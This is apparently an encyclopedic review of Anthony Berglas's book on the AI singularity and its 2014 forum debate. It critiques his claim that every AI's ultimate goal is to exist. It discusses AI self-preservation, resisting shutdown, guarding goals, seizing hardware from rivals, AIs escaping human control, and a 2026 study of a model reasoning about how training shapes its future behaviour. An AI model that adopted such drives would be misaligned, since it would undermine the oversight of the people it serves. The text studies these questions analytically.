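# Anthony Berglas's "When Computers Can Think: The Artificial Intelligence Singularity" (2015)

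## What the book covers and why it says computers will think

*When Computers Can Think: The Artificial Intelligence Singularity* is a book for general readers about whether machines could come to think, how that might happen, and what such machines would want. Anthony Berglas published it himself as an ebook on 28 February 2015, and a 484-page paperback followed on 8 March through the self-publishing service CreateSpace. The "singularity" is the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and go on improving beyond human control. Reaching it requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. To predict how an AGI would behave, Berglas uses natural selection, the process by which variants that are better at persisting and copying themselves become more common.

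Berglas had been writing about computers for years before the book, and was unenthusiastic about most of their uses. In *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* (2008), he argued from the history of bureaucracies such as the Australian Tax Office that massive automation had not raised their real efficiency since the 1950s, because added bureaucratic complexity used up the time that individual workers saved. In the same year he began *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, the essay that led to the book. It reached a ninth draft in January 2012, and a note at the top now directs readers to the book's website. In that draft, Berglas says he worked out the main ideas largely independently of Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He also mentions two small daughters, which partly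 explains the essay's title.

According to the publisher's description, the book opens with technical and rhetorical arguments for and against thinking machines, and a discussion of how useful words like "creative" and "self aware" are. The second part, the largest, describes existing AI techniques. Berglas also considers how half-intelligent tools will affect society in the medium term, and reviews the history of existing technologies. Part III covers motives and natural selection, judging by draft extracts that Berglas posted on an online forum before publication.

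### Could a machine think at all?

Berglas's basic argument starts from the fact that people think. Unless something supernatural is going on, they do it through electrochemical processes in the brain, and anybody who could understand and simulate those processes would have an intelligent machine. In the 2012 essay Berglas calls this an existence proof, and adds that engineers probably won't need to simulate a brain, because there are many ways to build an intelligent machine. The argument shows only that such a machine is possible, and he admits that he can't predict how hard it would be to build.

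Berglas deals briefly with the standard objections. When philosophers ask whether a computer would have real intelligence or just simulate it, he answers that they can't name a measurable property that would distinguish the two. This answer is good enough for predicting what a machine will do, but it leaves open whether the machine would experience anything.

Other critics appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Roughly, any consistent formal system with a mechanical list of axioms and enough arithmetic will leave some true statements unprovable. Berglas replies that this only stops computers from being omniscient, and people aren't omniscient either. This doesn't quite answer the usual form of the argument, which is that a human mathematician can see the truth of the statement the system can't prove. Berglas's conclusion is still roughly right, because the mathematician can only see it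 by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that intelligence needs quantum computing. Berglas thinks it most unlikely that brains work that way, and wonders whether Penrose should stick to physics.

To get some grip on the difficulty, he turns to genetics. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which would fit on an old audio CD of 700 megabytes. Berglas takes the 1.5% of it that encodes genes, guesses that 10% of that has to do with intelligence, and multiplies by the 1% difference between human and chimpanzee genes:

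700 MB × 10% × 1.5% × 1% ≈ 0.01 MB

So the "software" that separates a person from a chimpanzee might be ten kilobytes. Berglas concludes that a few clever insights could solve AI suddenly, and that superhuman intelligence might not be much harder to produce than human intelligence, given how little it took to get from ape to human.

The 10% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out DNA outside the genes, some of which matters, as Berglas says. The larger problem is that a short program can still be hard to find. Ten kilobytes is 80,000 bits, so there are 2^80,000 strings of that length, and evolution searched for millions of years across a great many apes. Berglas is more convincing when he says that babies aren't born intelligent and that the genome holds only the core algorithms and structures that let them become intelligent. Modern AI is somewhat similar, in that the code that defines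 and trains a model is tiny compared with the billions of numbers the model learns from data.

Berglas's estimate of the hardware needed is just as rough, and he calls it crude. He judged that desktop computers could by then handle speech almost as well as people. The brain areas that handle speech take up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. If a desktop can do the work of one ten-thousandth of a brain, then a machine ten thousand times faster should match the whole brain. This assumes that all brain tissue does work of similar difficulty and, generously, that the speech software of the day did everything those brain areas do. The estimate led Berglas to think that computers were already nearly powerful enough, and that people just didn't yet know how to write the software.

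### What the survey of techniques is for

The book therefore has a long second part. According to the publisher's description, it is meant to ground philosophical discussion in "real, practical technologies" and give predictions a more realistic basis. The 2012 essay covers much of the same material more briefly, and its examples show how technology might ground the discussion.

Logic-based programs store facts as statements and derive new ones by rule. If a program is given the facts that the murderer is either the butler or the widow, that nobody with an alibi is the murderer, and that the widow has an alibi, it can deduce that the butler did it. Theorem provers do the same with far larger sets of facts. Logic-based programs have difficulty with exceptions. A rule that all birds fly contradicts the fact that penguins are flightless birds, but if the rule is weakened to say that only some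 birds fly, the program can no longer conclude that sparrows do.

Bayesian expert systems work with probabilities instead. A Bayesian network might link diseases to symptoms, with the probability of each symptom given each disease, so that the program can reason backwards from symptoms to causes. Mycin, a program from the early 1970s, could analyse bacterial infections about as well as people could, but it had difficulty with uncertainty. Berglas explains that Bayesian networks became practical after researchers developed fast approximation methods in the late 1980s.

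Vision programs build a model of real objects from camera images, and this part of the survey helps most with the philosophical question of whether computers can understand anything. A program that stores the facts that sparrows are birds and that birds have feathers can deduce that sparrows have feathers. But "feather" is only a symbol to the program and could just as well be "S-123". Adding that feathers are long, flat and light only adds more symbols. Berglas thinks that really understanding what a feather is requires being able to see and touch it. This turns the vague question about understanding into one about sensors and recognition, on which engineers can make progress.

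The book also describes speech programs, which turn sound into words. Robotics connects sensing to movement, and Berglas traces it from factory arms that repeated a fixed path to driverless cars. In a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, such cars crossed unfamiliar desert tracks, and two years later six vehicles handled simulated city streets. Computational neuroscience models real neurons, often as simplified units that add up incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. Berglas considers these models useful for studying the brain, but says they need far too much computing power to be used for anything else.

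### SHRDLU and the trouble with "neural networks"

Berglas especially praises SHRDLU, an early program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. It took typed English instructions about a small world of blocks. When a user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU first stated which block it took "it" to mean, then carried out the instruction. It could also learn a new word, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and use it afterwards.

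In comments on the forum where the extracts appeared, Berglas defended the optimism of that period. Computers had a few kilobytes of memory, people had only just started to program, and yet SHRDLU "really did understand its tiny world of logical blocks". After a decade of such progress, he thought, it was entirely reasonable to expect real intelligence before long. (He joked that Winograd had cheated a bit by using the language Lisp, since the same program would take much longer to write in C++.)

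The word "tiny" matters because nobody can write down every relevant fact about the world outside the blocks, as a programmer can for the blocks themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, describes disappointment as the main theme of the field's long history, with techniques that impressed on toy problems in the lab and then failed to scale up. Berglas knew this history and described it more kindly, saying that the researchers had picked the low-hanging fruit.

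His remarks on neural networks have aged much worse. A neural network is a large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the inputs produce the right outputs. In the 2012 essay Berglas granted that such networks have an "uncanny ability" to learn complex and noisy relationships. But he said they learn an unintelligible array of numbers, and he thought their use for higher-level reasoning was probably limited. On the forum he wrote that he hated the term because it lumped together such different things as perceptrons (simple trainable units, loosely inspired by neurons), models of brain cells, and real neurons. He thought perceptrons solved practical problems but were not the answer to everything "as some would have you believe". He accepted that perceptrons whose outputs feed back into the network could in principle compute anything a computer can, but he reserved his praise for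 newer kernel methods, which recast data so that a simple procedure can sort it.

In late 2026 the leading AI systems are neural networks, and they do most of the tasks that the book's survey divides among separate techniques. A single model can hold a conversation, interpret a photograph, write and debug a program, and prove new theorems. Berglas expected neural networks to be weakest at higher-level reasoning. He was wrong about this, as were many people in the field in 2012. He was right that the numbers inside a network are unintelligible. Researchers can interpret parts of what happens inside a large network, but they still can't fully explain how it reaches an answer.

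Berglas guessed that the successful approach would be a mixture of logic, Bayesian networks, decision trees and some neural nets, with little concern for theoretical tidiness. He called it an *Eierlegende Wollmilchsau*, the German for an imaginary pig that lays eggs and gives wool and milk. Today's systems are also mixtures, but in different proportions, with a central neural network that calls on search engines, calculators or proof checkers when needed. Understanding didn't require touch either. These models learned about feathers from text and pictures, and they answer questions about feathers very well. Berglas can't consistently object that they still don't really understand, because he told philosophers to name a measurable difference.

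### From useful tools to machines that improve themselves

Berglas expects AGI to arise through what the publisher describes as a succession of ever more intelligent software tools that people put to use in the real world, rather than through a single breakthrough. In the extracts, he explains that AI applications are expensive to build and that there are always more candidates than money to fund them. A few succeed, gather "functional and political momentum" and attract the resources to grow, while the others fade away. He notes that usefulness is only one reason an application gets funded. The same competition goes on inside a program, where a better theorem prover replaces the old one, which for practical purposes dies.

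At this stage the software is passive and people make all the choices. Berglas expects that as the software becomes more intelligent, it will take a more direct interest in its own survival and help persuade people that it deserves more development. This is the weakest step in the sequence, and it depends on his claim that every agent's ultimate goal is to exist.

Then the software learns to program. Berglas considers this a modest step, because planning a series of actions is "essentially the same task" as writing a computer program, and computers could already plan well. A machine that programs about as well as its makers can improve a copy of itself, and the copy, being slightly smarter, can improve the next one. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Berglas contrasts it with aeroplanes, which do not design new aeroplanes. More hardware speeds up the process, and a smarter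 program is better at obtaining hardware.

Berglas says that the process is exponential, like a nuclear chain reaction. Whether it is depends on something he doesn't spell out. Write I for the machine's intelligence and suppose that it grows at a rate

dI/dt = k·I^p

where k is a positive constant and p measures how much being smarter helps with becoming smarter still. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is more than 1, the formula runs off to infinity in a finite time. If p is less than 1, the machine keeps improving but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, because every gain makes the next one harder to find. The nearest thing Berglas has to an argument about p is the ten kilobytes between chimpanzee and human, which he takes as a sign that the problem doesn't get steeply harder.

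His own illustration could be read as showing either a chain reaction or a process that runs out. The 2012 essay includes an imaginary interview with HAL, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the extracts refer back to an updated version of it. HAL says it found 10,345 errors in its own code on the first pass, 234 more when it ran the corrected version, and none since. Since the error correction runs out, the chain reaction has to come from the redesigns, which HAL says are still going on.

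Berglas also assumes that computing power will keep growing. In the extracts he sees no reason why Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, should end, and he pictures an AGI whose ability to think doubles every two years or so. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who finds that belief in the singularity can often seem religious, includes the same assumption when he defines it as an AI that is better than people at AI research, with "an unending Moore's law mixed in". Progress on individual chips has since slowed, and AI companies have kept their computing power growing largely by buying far more chips and running them in parallel. The growth Berglas counted on did arrive, but it now depends on people choosing to spend the money. He also underrated how much it would matter. In 2012 he thought that hardware rarely held AI research back, but neural networks turned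 out to improve a great deal when given more data and computation.

The early steps of the route seem to have held up as of 2026. AI arrived as a series of products, each somewhat more capable than the last, and the successful ones attracted enormous amounts of money and hardware. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and remote staff help when a car gets stuck. This is close to what Berglas predicted, though he imagined the staff in India. He expected the demand for common sense to come from robots working outside the factory, but it came first from people typing questions into a chat window.

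Programmers now hand much of their work to AI, including work on the next generation of AI systems. The loop Berglas described has therefore begun, though people still choose what to train and pay for the chips. In the 2012 essay, he expected a machine to go from barely intelligent to "hyper intelligent" in a very short time once it could improve itself at all. So far, the slower account, in which AI advances through successive tools, fits the record better.

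## The claim that every agent's ultimate goal is to exist

Berglas claims that every agent's ultimate goal is to exist, including a machine that keeps improving itself. This is the most distinctive idea in the book. It appears in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong that carried the book extracts. Berglas disagrees with the many people worried about AI at the time who believed that a machine could have almost any goal and that it would keep whatever goal it had. He thinks both beliefs are wrong.

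### Goals according to Bostrom and Omohundro

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine can use that skill for anything, so a brilliant one could care only about calculating the digits of pi or making paper clips. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to build in. He also allows that some combinations might not last. For example, a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

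An AI might want anything, which makes its behavior hard to predict, but some things, such as money or computing power, are useful whatever one wants. An instrumental goal is one pursued as a means to another goal, and Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), called such goals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture about the paper, gives the example of a chess robot that will resist being turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to get more resources, with little regard for who gets hurt.

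Both writers also expect an AI to protect its final goal from change, because it will judge any change by the goal it has now. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against the original goal, so the book lover has a strong reason to prevent the change. In unusual cases an agent might still change its goals. For example, it might adopt a real desire for revenge because other agents who could see that desire would leave the agent alone. Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A program whose only goal is to produce digits of pi loses nothing when somebody deletes it, provided that an identical copy carries on.

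### Berglas's reversal

Berglas agrees that a dead machine can't win at chess, but he thinks everybody is wrong to conclude that existing is a means to winning. In his view, existing is the "one and only super goal", and playing chess is a means to it.

Berglas argues that the goal of an apple tree's genes is to exist, and that the tree makes juicy apples because they get people to look after it. Similarly, a toaster that doesn't cook toast ends up in a rubbish tip. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played as well as it could, and if it had played badly, its makers would have given up and turned it off. Deep Blue is an awkward example, because IBM retired it even though it beat the world champion in 1997. Berglas says an AI likewise makes paper clips because its owners would otherwise turn it off, though this needn't be a conscious choice, any more than making apples is for the tree.

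Once people lose control of the machine and can't turn it off, it no longer has a reason to make paper clips. Berglas imagines several superintelligent paper-clip makers, one of which loses its goal through a programming error, leaving only "the intrinsic goal of existing". Because it uses no resources on paper clips, it becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. Giving an AI a goal is therefore like balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil up for a while, but eventually a puff of wind will knock it over, and it won't right itself.

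Omohundro had also brought evolution into his argument, to explain why competition pushes agents to pursue their goals more consistently. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and competitors can exploit preferences like that. Berglas says competition determines the goals themselves, which it doesn't do in Omohundro's account.

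### The argument in steps

Berglas doesn't list his premises, but the post and his comments under it contain these:

1. AIs will differ from one another, because of errors, redesigns and imperfect copying.
2. They will compete, because there will never be enough hardware to run every program.
3. Any goal besides existing uses up resources that could have gone into existing.
4. No AI can prevent its goals from drifting for ever.
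5. So the AIs that remain in the long run will be those whose goals are directed at existing.

This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but Berglas also uses it, less convincingly, to support two other claims. He says that the orthogonality thesis is "plain wrong", so an AI can't have just any goal. He also says that every agent, including today's, already has existence as its ultimate goal.

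Neither conclusion follows. If an AI makes paper clips for a thousand years before a rival replaces it, then an intelligent paper-clip maker was possible, and the orthogonality thesis is only that such agents are possible. If the paper-clip maker had wanted only to exist all along, it would have had no other goal to lose. In the comments on the post, Berglas conceded much of this and more or less abandoned the claim in its title, writing that the thesis is "obviously sound for an instant" and that the real issue is whether goals are stable.

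The argument is still important because it bears on whether strange goals last. As one commenter pointed out, an AI that makes paper clips for a nanosecond is no threat to anybody. The usual story of AI catastrophe depends on a machine keeping a strange goal while it improves itself enormously.

### How fast would the paper-clip makers lose?

Berglas gives no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the AI that has lost its goal grows by 10% per period, while its rivals, which spend a little on paper clips, grow by 9.5%. It starts with a millionth of their hardware. After n periods, its hardware as a fraction of theirs is

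0.000001 × (1.10 / 1.095)^n

and this reaches 1 when

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.10 / 1.095) ≈ 3,030

The AI draws level in about eight years if a period is a day, or three thousand years if it is a year. The growth can't be literal, since by then the rivals would have grown by a factor of more than 10^119, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But the same calculation works for a fixed stock of hardware, so a very small advantage is enough if nobody interferes and the AI keeps gaining on its rivals by the same half a percent or so each period.

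The rivals have plenty of time to interfere, since after 1,000 periods the deviant AI still has only about a ten-thousandth of their hardware. Suppose they find and destroy a fraction d of the deviant's hardware every period. The deviant then gains ground only if 1.10 × (1 − d) is more than 1.095, so d must be below about 0.45%. If the rivals destroy 1% per period, the deviant falls further behind. Even if policing slows the rivals' growth by another half a point, destroying 1% is still just enough to keep the deviant from gaining ground. The policing wouldn't have to be very effective, but it could never stop, because new deviants would keep appearing.

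The 9.5% figure also makes Berglas's argument look stronger than it is. An AI that values a paper clip in the distant future as much as one today can put everything into growth now and make its paper clips later. Until then it grows just as fast as an AI that only wants to exist. A commenter on the post made roughly this point, saying that the winner might be whichever AI is more patient, and that a power-hungry AI could easily be the impatient one. Berglas's argument depends on the paper-clip maker wasting resources early on, while it still has competitors, and an intelligent one would have every reason to avoid that.

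One commenter objected that a newly built AI hasn't been through any natural selection, so it may do almost anything. Another replied that the number of iterations matters more than the number of years. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics within decades, and an AI that sent out slightly varied copies of itself, or simulated variants to see which did best, could evolve far faster than people do.

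Something like selection already happens in AI training, where reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common in a model. So Berglas was right to think about AI traits in terms of selection. But training selects for whatever the developers reward, which needn't have anything to do with the model's continued existence.

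### Could an AI guard its goals?

The most direct objection in the thread was that the original paper-clip maker would foresee this. It would spend resources protecting its goal and destroy AIs with competing goals while they were young, since that leads to more paper clips in the long run. This is the early policing from the example, and it follows directly from Omohundro's reasoning about the book lover. The pencil comparison leaves out this policing, because a pencil can't notice that it has started to tip.

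Several commenters doubted that an AI could keep its goal even if it wanted to. An AI that redesigns itself has to predict how a more complicated successor will behave, so the less intelligent version has to check the more intelligent one. Someone else suggested that survival might require constant adaptation, which fixed values would prevent. That worry seems weaker, because a paper-clip maker can constantly change its methods, and even act like a ruthless survivor if that leads to more paper clips, without changing its final goal.

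People in the thread also argued about where the drift would end. One commenter said that an AI that doesn't guard its values will drift until it happens on values that include guarding them, and then stop. The reply was that it would stop at the goal of existing, because selection would keep it there. But an AI could drift into any of many quite different goals, along with a determination to protect that goal, and stay there for a very long time.

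There is now a little evidence that AI systems can at least think about this. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that while reading transcripts from standard tests of a language model at the safety organization Apollo Research, they noticed the model occasionally reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it might consider that training could reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account in deciding what to do, and did so in settings that didn't mention training.

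Goal-guarding requires this sort of reasoning, and one commenter in 2014 had doubted that an AI would guard its goals unless somebody coded that in or selection produced it. But the evidence is limited. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out how to earn reward during reinforcement learning, which is different from defending a settled goal. The model also seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted, though the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. And nobody has shown that it could protect a goal successfully, let alone through thousands of redesigns.

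So a capable AI would probably try to keep its goals, but nobody knows whether it could do so forever. Berglas's argument works only if the AI eventually fails, and fails badly enough that the other AIs don't catch the result.

### What if there is only one?

One AI might get a head start and eliminate its competitors before they become powerful. Bostrom calls a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals a singleton. Berglas accepts that natural selection wouldn't apply to a single AI without competition, but he thinks this state would be unstable, because any part of the AI that started to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. In the comments he added that a world-controlling AI would have to run on many computers, with many somewhat independent processes, and would almost certainly fragment to some extent. Even an AI that stayed in one piece would have competing ideas inside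 it, as people do.

The competition Berglas describes inside an AI is mostly between components, not final goals. When the AI replaces an old theorem prover with a better one, it judges which is more useful by the goal it already has, so the replacement leaves that goal unchanged. For Berglas's argument to work, some part of the AI would have to spread without being useful to the whole, as a cancer does. That can happen, but bodies suppress cancers for decades, and a superintelligence that knew its own code might do a lot better.

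Distance is a better reason to expect fragmentation. Signals take longer to travel between cities than across a room, and a commenter suggested that copies of an AI in different cities might be something like children. Copies around different stars would be out of touch for years at a time. Berglas's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that have spread very far and lasted a very long time, and it applies much less to the first few decades after somebody builds one.

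### Does everything that survives want to survive?

Berglas claims that existence is already the ultimate goal of every agent. When a commenter asked whether a rock's goal is to exist, Berglas said no, because a rock is passive. He said that a worm's goal, however, "is most certainly to exist", or more precisely that this is the goal of its genes. When the commenter brought up volcanoes and flowing water, Berglas explained that by "passive" he meant unable to produce offspring that resemble their parents.

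Berglas's claim makes "goal" mean whatever copying and selection tend to favour, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom uses the word that way. For Omohundro, an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Deep Blue compared chess positions, and nothing in its program represented IBM's budget. It would have played the winning move even if winning were sure to get it scrapped. Playing good chess may explain why Deep Blue existed for as long as it did, but the program didn't choose moves in order to keep existing. One commenter said that Berglas had "metaphysicalised" the idea of an evolutionary goal, which seems about right.

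The problem with this claim is clearer for designed agents. As another commenter noted, an engineer could build an AI to carry out a task and then shut itself down. That AI would have a goal other than existing, and the goal would come from the engineer. Berglas is right about what survives in the sense that such an AI wouldn't be around for long.

The two views predict different behaviour, so the disagreement isn't only about words. In a case that also comes from the thread, a paper-clip maker has turned all the matter it can reach into paper clips, except for its own hardware. A machine that really wants paper clips has a reason to turn itself into the last few, while one whose super goal is to exist will stop and keep its hardware.

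People are the obvious test of this claim, since natural selection has shaped their ancestors for billions of years. Commenters raised suicide, celibacy and dying for strangers as counterexamples. Berglas called them good ones and said he would use them, but replied that such behaviour is rare. He found art harder to explain, then linked it to creativity, which helps people survive, and added that most people spend little time painting.

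The rarity of monks is a fair defence of the claim that selection shapes populations, but not of the claim that any agent has existence as its one super goal, which a single sincere monk is enough to refute. The extracts' fallback is that some goals are suboptimal divergences that selection will probably correct. But contraception isn't rare. Selection gave people a desire for sex, which used to result in children reliably enough, and a great many people now satisfy that desire while avoiding having children. This suggests that even a very long period of selection leaves agents with a mixture of goals that once helped their ancestors, and without any overriding goal of existing.

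In the thread, Berglas retreated to a weaker claim. He wrote that if there are several AIs and their goals are at all unstable, the ones that exist will be those with the goals best suited to existing, which he called "a tautology". He admitted that it is unclear what those goals would be. This claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer implies that the surviving AIs will want to exist. As long as people decide which programs to run, the best goal for surviving could be to please them.

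It is also unclear what must continue for an AI to keep existing. In a passage headed "Recursive annihilation", Berglas notes that an AI which rewrites itself stops using its previous version, so self-improvement looks like suicide from the old version's point of view. He answers that salmon die after breeding, yet there are still salmon. In the comments, he says that what counts for an AI is its lineage of code. But after enough redesigns, none of the original code may remain. Bostrom suggests that for software like this, continuity of goals might be a key part of survival. If so, the paper-clip maker that lost its goal died rather than becoming better at existing, and something else took over its computers.

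### The argument again in 2026

The idea returned to LessWrong in April 2026 in a more careful form. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) grants that a genius paper-clip maker is logically possible and denies only that such a goal is a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay thus separates logical possibility from plausibility, which Berglas had merged.

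The book also gives a better reason for thinking that goals other than existing put an AI at a disadvantage. "Paper clip" is a human-scale idea, and an AI whose understanding of physics keeps changing would have to keep translating it into new terms. It would also have to keep treating paper clips as its final purpose even after discovering that this purpose was an accident of training. Competing AIs without such a goal would have to do neither. Even a patient paper-clip maker would have this disadvantage, though nobody has measured it and it might be tiny.

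Lumpenspace treats the possibility of a single dominant AI as the strongest objection and replies, much as Berglas did, that an AI without rivals would still have to struggle to survive. It would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it can't fully model. Lumpenspace also names evidence that would count against the essay's argument, such as AI models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.

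Critics in the comments answered that the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover which goals would emerge from a competition. Some goals are more likely to emerge than others. Other commenters thought that goals survive changes of understanding quite easily, since physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Somebody replied that losing faith in God can change a person's goals a great deal. Both points are true of people, but they don't settle which kind of change an AI would go through.

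Lumpenspace also disagrees with Berglas about which goal wins. Berglas says it is existing, while Lumpenspace says it is the pursuit of greater intelligence, because intelligence helps in every environment. One commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves easily and adopt each other's methods might beat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That may be so, but ants still exist, which is Berglas's only measure of success.

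## What kind of mind selection would produce, and why it might threaten people

Berglas expects the winners of a long competition between AIs to be good at existing, and he doubts that kindness would help them. To explain why, he opens one of the book passages in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* by remarking that most atheists believe in God, meaning that they treat right and wrong, or love and kindness, as facts of nature. He thinks these are instincts that people have because they helped their ancestors leave grandchildren.

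### Why people have morals

People survive better in tribes, and tribes work better when their members follow rules. People who believe the rules are real tend to keep them even when they would gain by cheating, so they will probably stay in the tribe and raise children there. Berglas imagines an old lady leaving the social security office with her pension in her purse. Most people don't think of killing her for the money, and wouldn't do it even if they were certain to get away with it. He says that people with weak moral values either "become corporate executives" or eventually get caught.

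He also says that members of corrupt societies are less likely to breed because those societies do badly. That doesn't fit the modern world, where many of the poorest and most corrupt countries have the highest birth rates. But his argument about individuals within a tribe doesn't depend on this claim.

A commenter objected that the origin of a moral belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Natural selection presumably also gave people the ability to count, and two and two still make four. Berglas replied that he was only describing where moral values come from, not prescribing what anyone ought to do. But in the same exchange he said moral values are not objective or universal. That claim goes beyond describing their history, and his evolutionary account doesn't establish it. The commenter pointed out that even if moral instincts aren't objective, careful reasoning might still find something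 that is.

Whether morality is objective matters for predicting AI, because a machine that could work out moral truths wouldn't need to inherit them. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, says the hope that an AI would become good this way rests on three premises. Moral claims must be true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones must be good for people, and an AI that knows them must act on them. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three. A utilitarian AI, for example, might decide that people use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with machines would produce more pleasure. So Berglas could give up his claim that morality isn't objective and still warn against counting on a clever machine to be good.

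### Four differences between people and an AGI

The first difference Berglas describes is that an AGI's mind has no fixed body. It can move from one computer to another, or run on many at once. In his updated HAL interview, the computer is the only crew member that can't die on the way to Jupiter, because it regularly radios its new memories back to Earth. To show how strange this is, he describes a teleporter that scans a passenger, prints an exact copy at the destination and then kills the original. Most people would hesitate to step in, though software routinely moves between computers this way.

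An AGI also wouldn't die of old age, since it could leave worn-out hardware behind. It could replace its software components at any time, whereas a person's genes combine only once in their life, so pieces of software could compete over minutes rather than the millennia over which genes compete. The AGI would spend much of its computing power designing better parts for itself, so its mind would keep changing. Berglas compares this to continuous brain surgery and notes that some of the new parts might alter its personality.

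The first two differences already apply to today's AI systems. Developers run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they can restart an old one from a saved file. The other two fit less well. A large neural network has no separate theorem prover that an engineer could remove and give to a rival, and the numbers inside a language model usually stay fixed after its release. Most rewriting happens between versions, and people decide when to do it.

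### Alice, Bob and Carol

It is hard to say how many AGIs there are when their parts are replaceable. Berglas begins with three AGIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, each on its own computer. Alice then spreads onto a fourth computer, so there are still three AGIs. Bob and Carol then share a fifth computer.

Next, Bob develops a better logic component and gives it to the other two, while Alice and Carol share new components for learning and planning. The old components fall out of use. As the exchanges continue, the three become more alike, until they are essentially one AGI running on five computers.

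Then Alice develops a component for game theory and keeps it secret to dominate the others. Bob and Carol stop sharing with Alice and win the struggle. They extract the game theory component and install it in themselves, then take over Alice's hardware. Later, one of the computers becomes isolated for a while and develops separately into Dave, who may then partly merge with Bob and Carol.

There is no clear way to count the AGIs at the end, or to say to what extent Alice is dead. Berglas compares this to bacteria, which pass each other small pieces of DNA called plasmids. Antibiotic resistance can spread this way, even between species. The bacterium that gives away a plasmid spends energy and gets no direct benefit, but the genes on the plasmid gain a new host. Similarly, Alice's best component succeeded even though Alice lost.

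This analogy is good, but it weakens Berglas's argument. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that when AI lineages share improvements freely, their lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Selection makes a whole animal protective of itself because the animal's genes mostly succeed or fail together. If a useful AI component can move to a more successful AI, it can survive without the AI it came from. The case of Alice, Bob and Carol therefore gives more reason to expect excellent components than to expect whole AIs with a strong drive to exist.

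### Love, cooperation and altruism

Berglas infers what an AGI would and wouldn't feel from what it wouldn't need. It wouldn't need children to replace it, so it would never feel parental love, which he considers the deepest kind. It wouldn't need a mate, and the closest it would come to sex is exchanging components. Without children there would be no parents to love either, so an AGI would lack the three strongest forms of human love.

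Berglas expects some cooperation among AGIs, because while there are several powerful ones, each would benefit from a reputation for honesty. He thinks they would calculate the pros and cons of each decision instead of "just doing the right thing", and would know that the others were doing the same. But they would need each other less than people do. A person needs other people because one brain can only do so much, whereas an AGI that wants more done can run its own mind on more hardware, including other AGIs' hardware.

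Berglas finds it difficult to see any motive for an AGI to be altruistic. He traces human altruism to helping children, family and tribe, and to a general wish to be liked. People are born with these feelings and don't understand their own minds well enough to remove them. But an AGI would have helped to program itself and could do whatever was best for its survival.

He overlooks the AGI's copies. In biology, a gene for helping relatives can spread if

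r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely they are related. For human siblings r is a half. For two identical copies of a program it is 1, so selection would favour a copy that sacrifices itself whenever the other copy gains more than it loses. That is far more altruism than people show. It wouldn't protect people, though, because they aren't related to the program at all. Hendrycks notes that people are much more closely related to cows, and that they wouldn't want AIs to treat them as people treat cows.

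A bigger gap in the inference is Berglas's assumption that an AGI can get a motive only from its own struggle to survive. Language models learn from human writing and pick up human habits for which they have no evolutionary need. A model that has never had a child can still learn to act considerately, whether or not it feels anything.

### From indifference to danger

An AGI without love or altruism would be indifferent to people, but indifference alone isn't a threat. Berglas supplies some of the steps from one to the other. He assumes that AIs will improve themselves until people no longer control them, and that they will compete for scarce hardware. If even one AI wanted to dominate the world and could, it would, and its rivals would effectively be dead because nothing would run them. He half admits that this last step is true by definition.

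The losers in that passage are other AIs, so the reader has to supply the steps that lead to a threat to people. At least one AGI must have both the desire and the ability to dominate. It must take resources that people need, which is plausible because computers use electricity and land. And it must value keeping people alive and well less than the resources they use, or less than avoiding the trouble they might cause.

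That last step is doubtful, at least for an early AGI, which would need people to run power stations and make chips. A machine that cared only about existing would have a strong reason to look after them until machines could do all of this work. Before then, the danger depends mostly on whether people keep control, and Berglas assumes they don't.

### Will people breed friendly machines?

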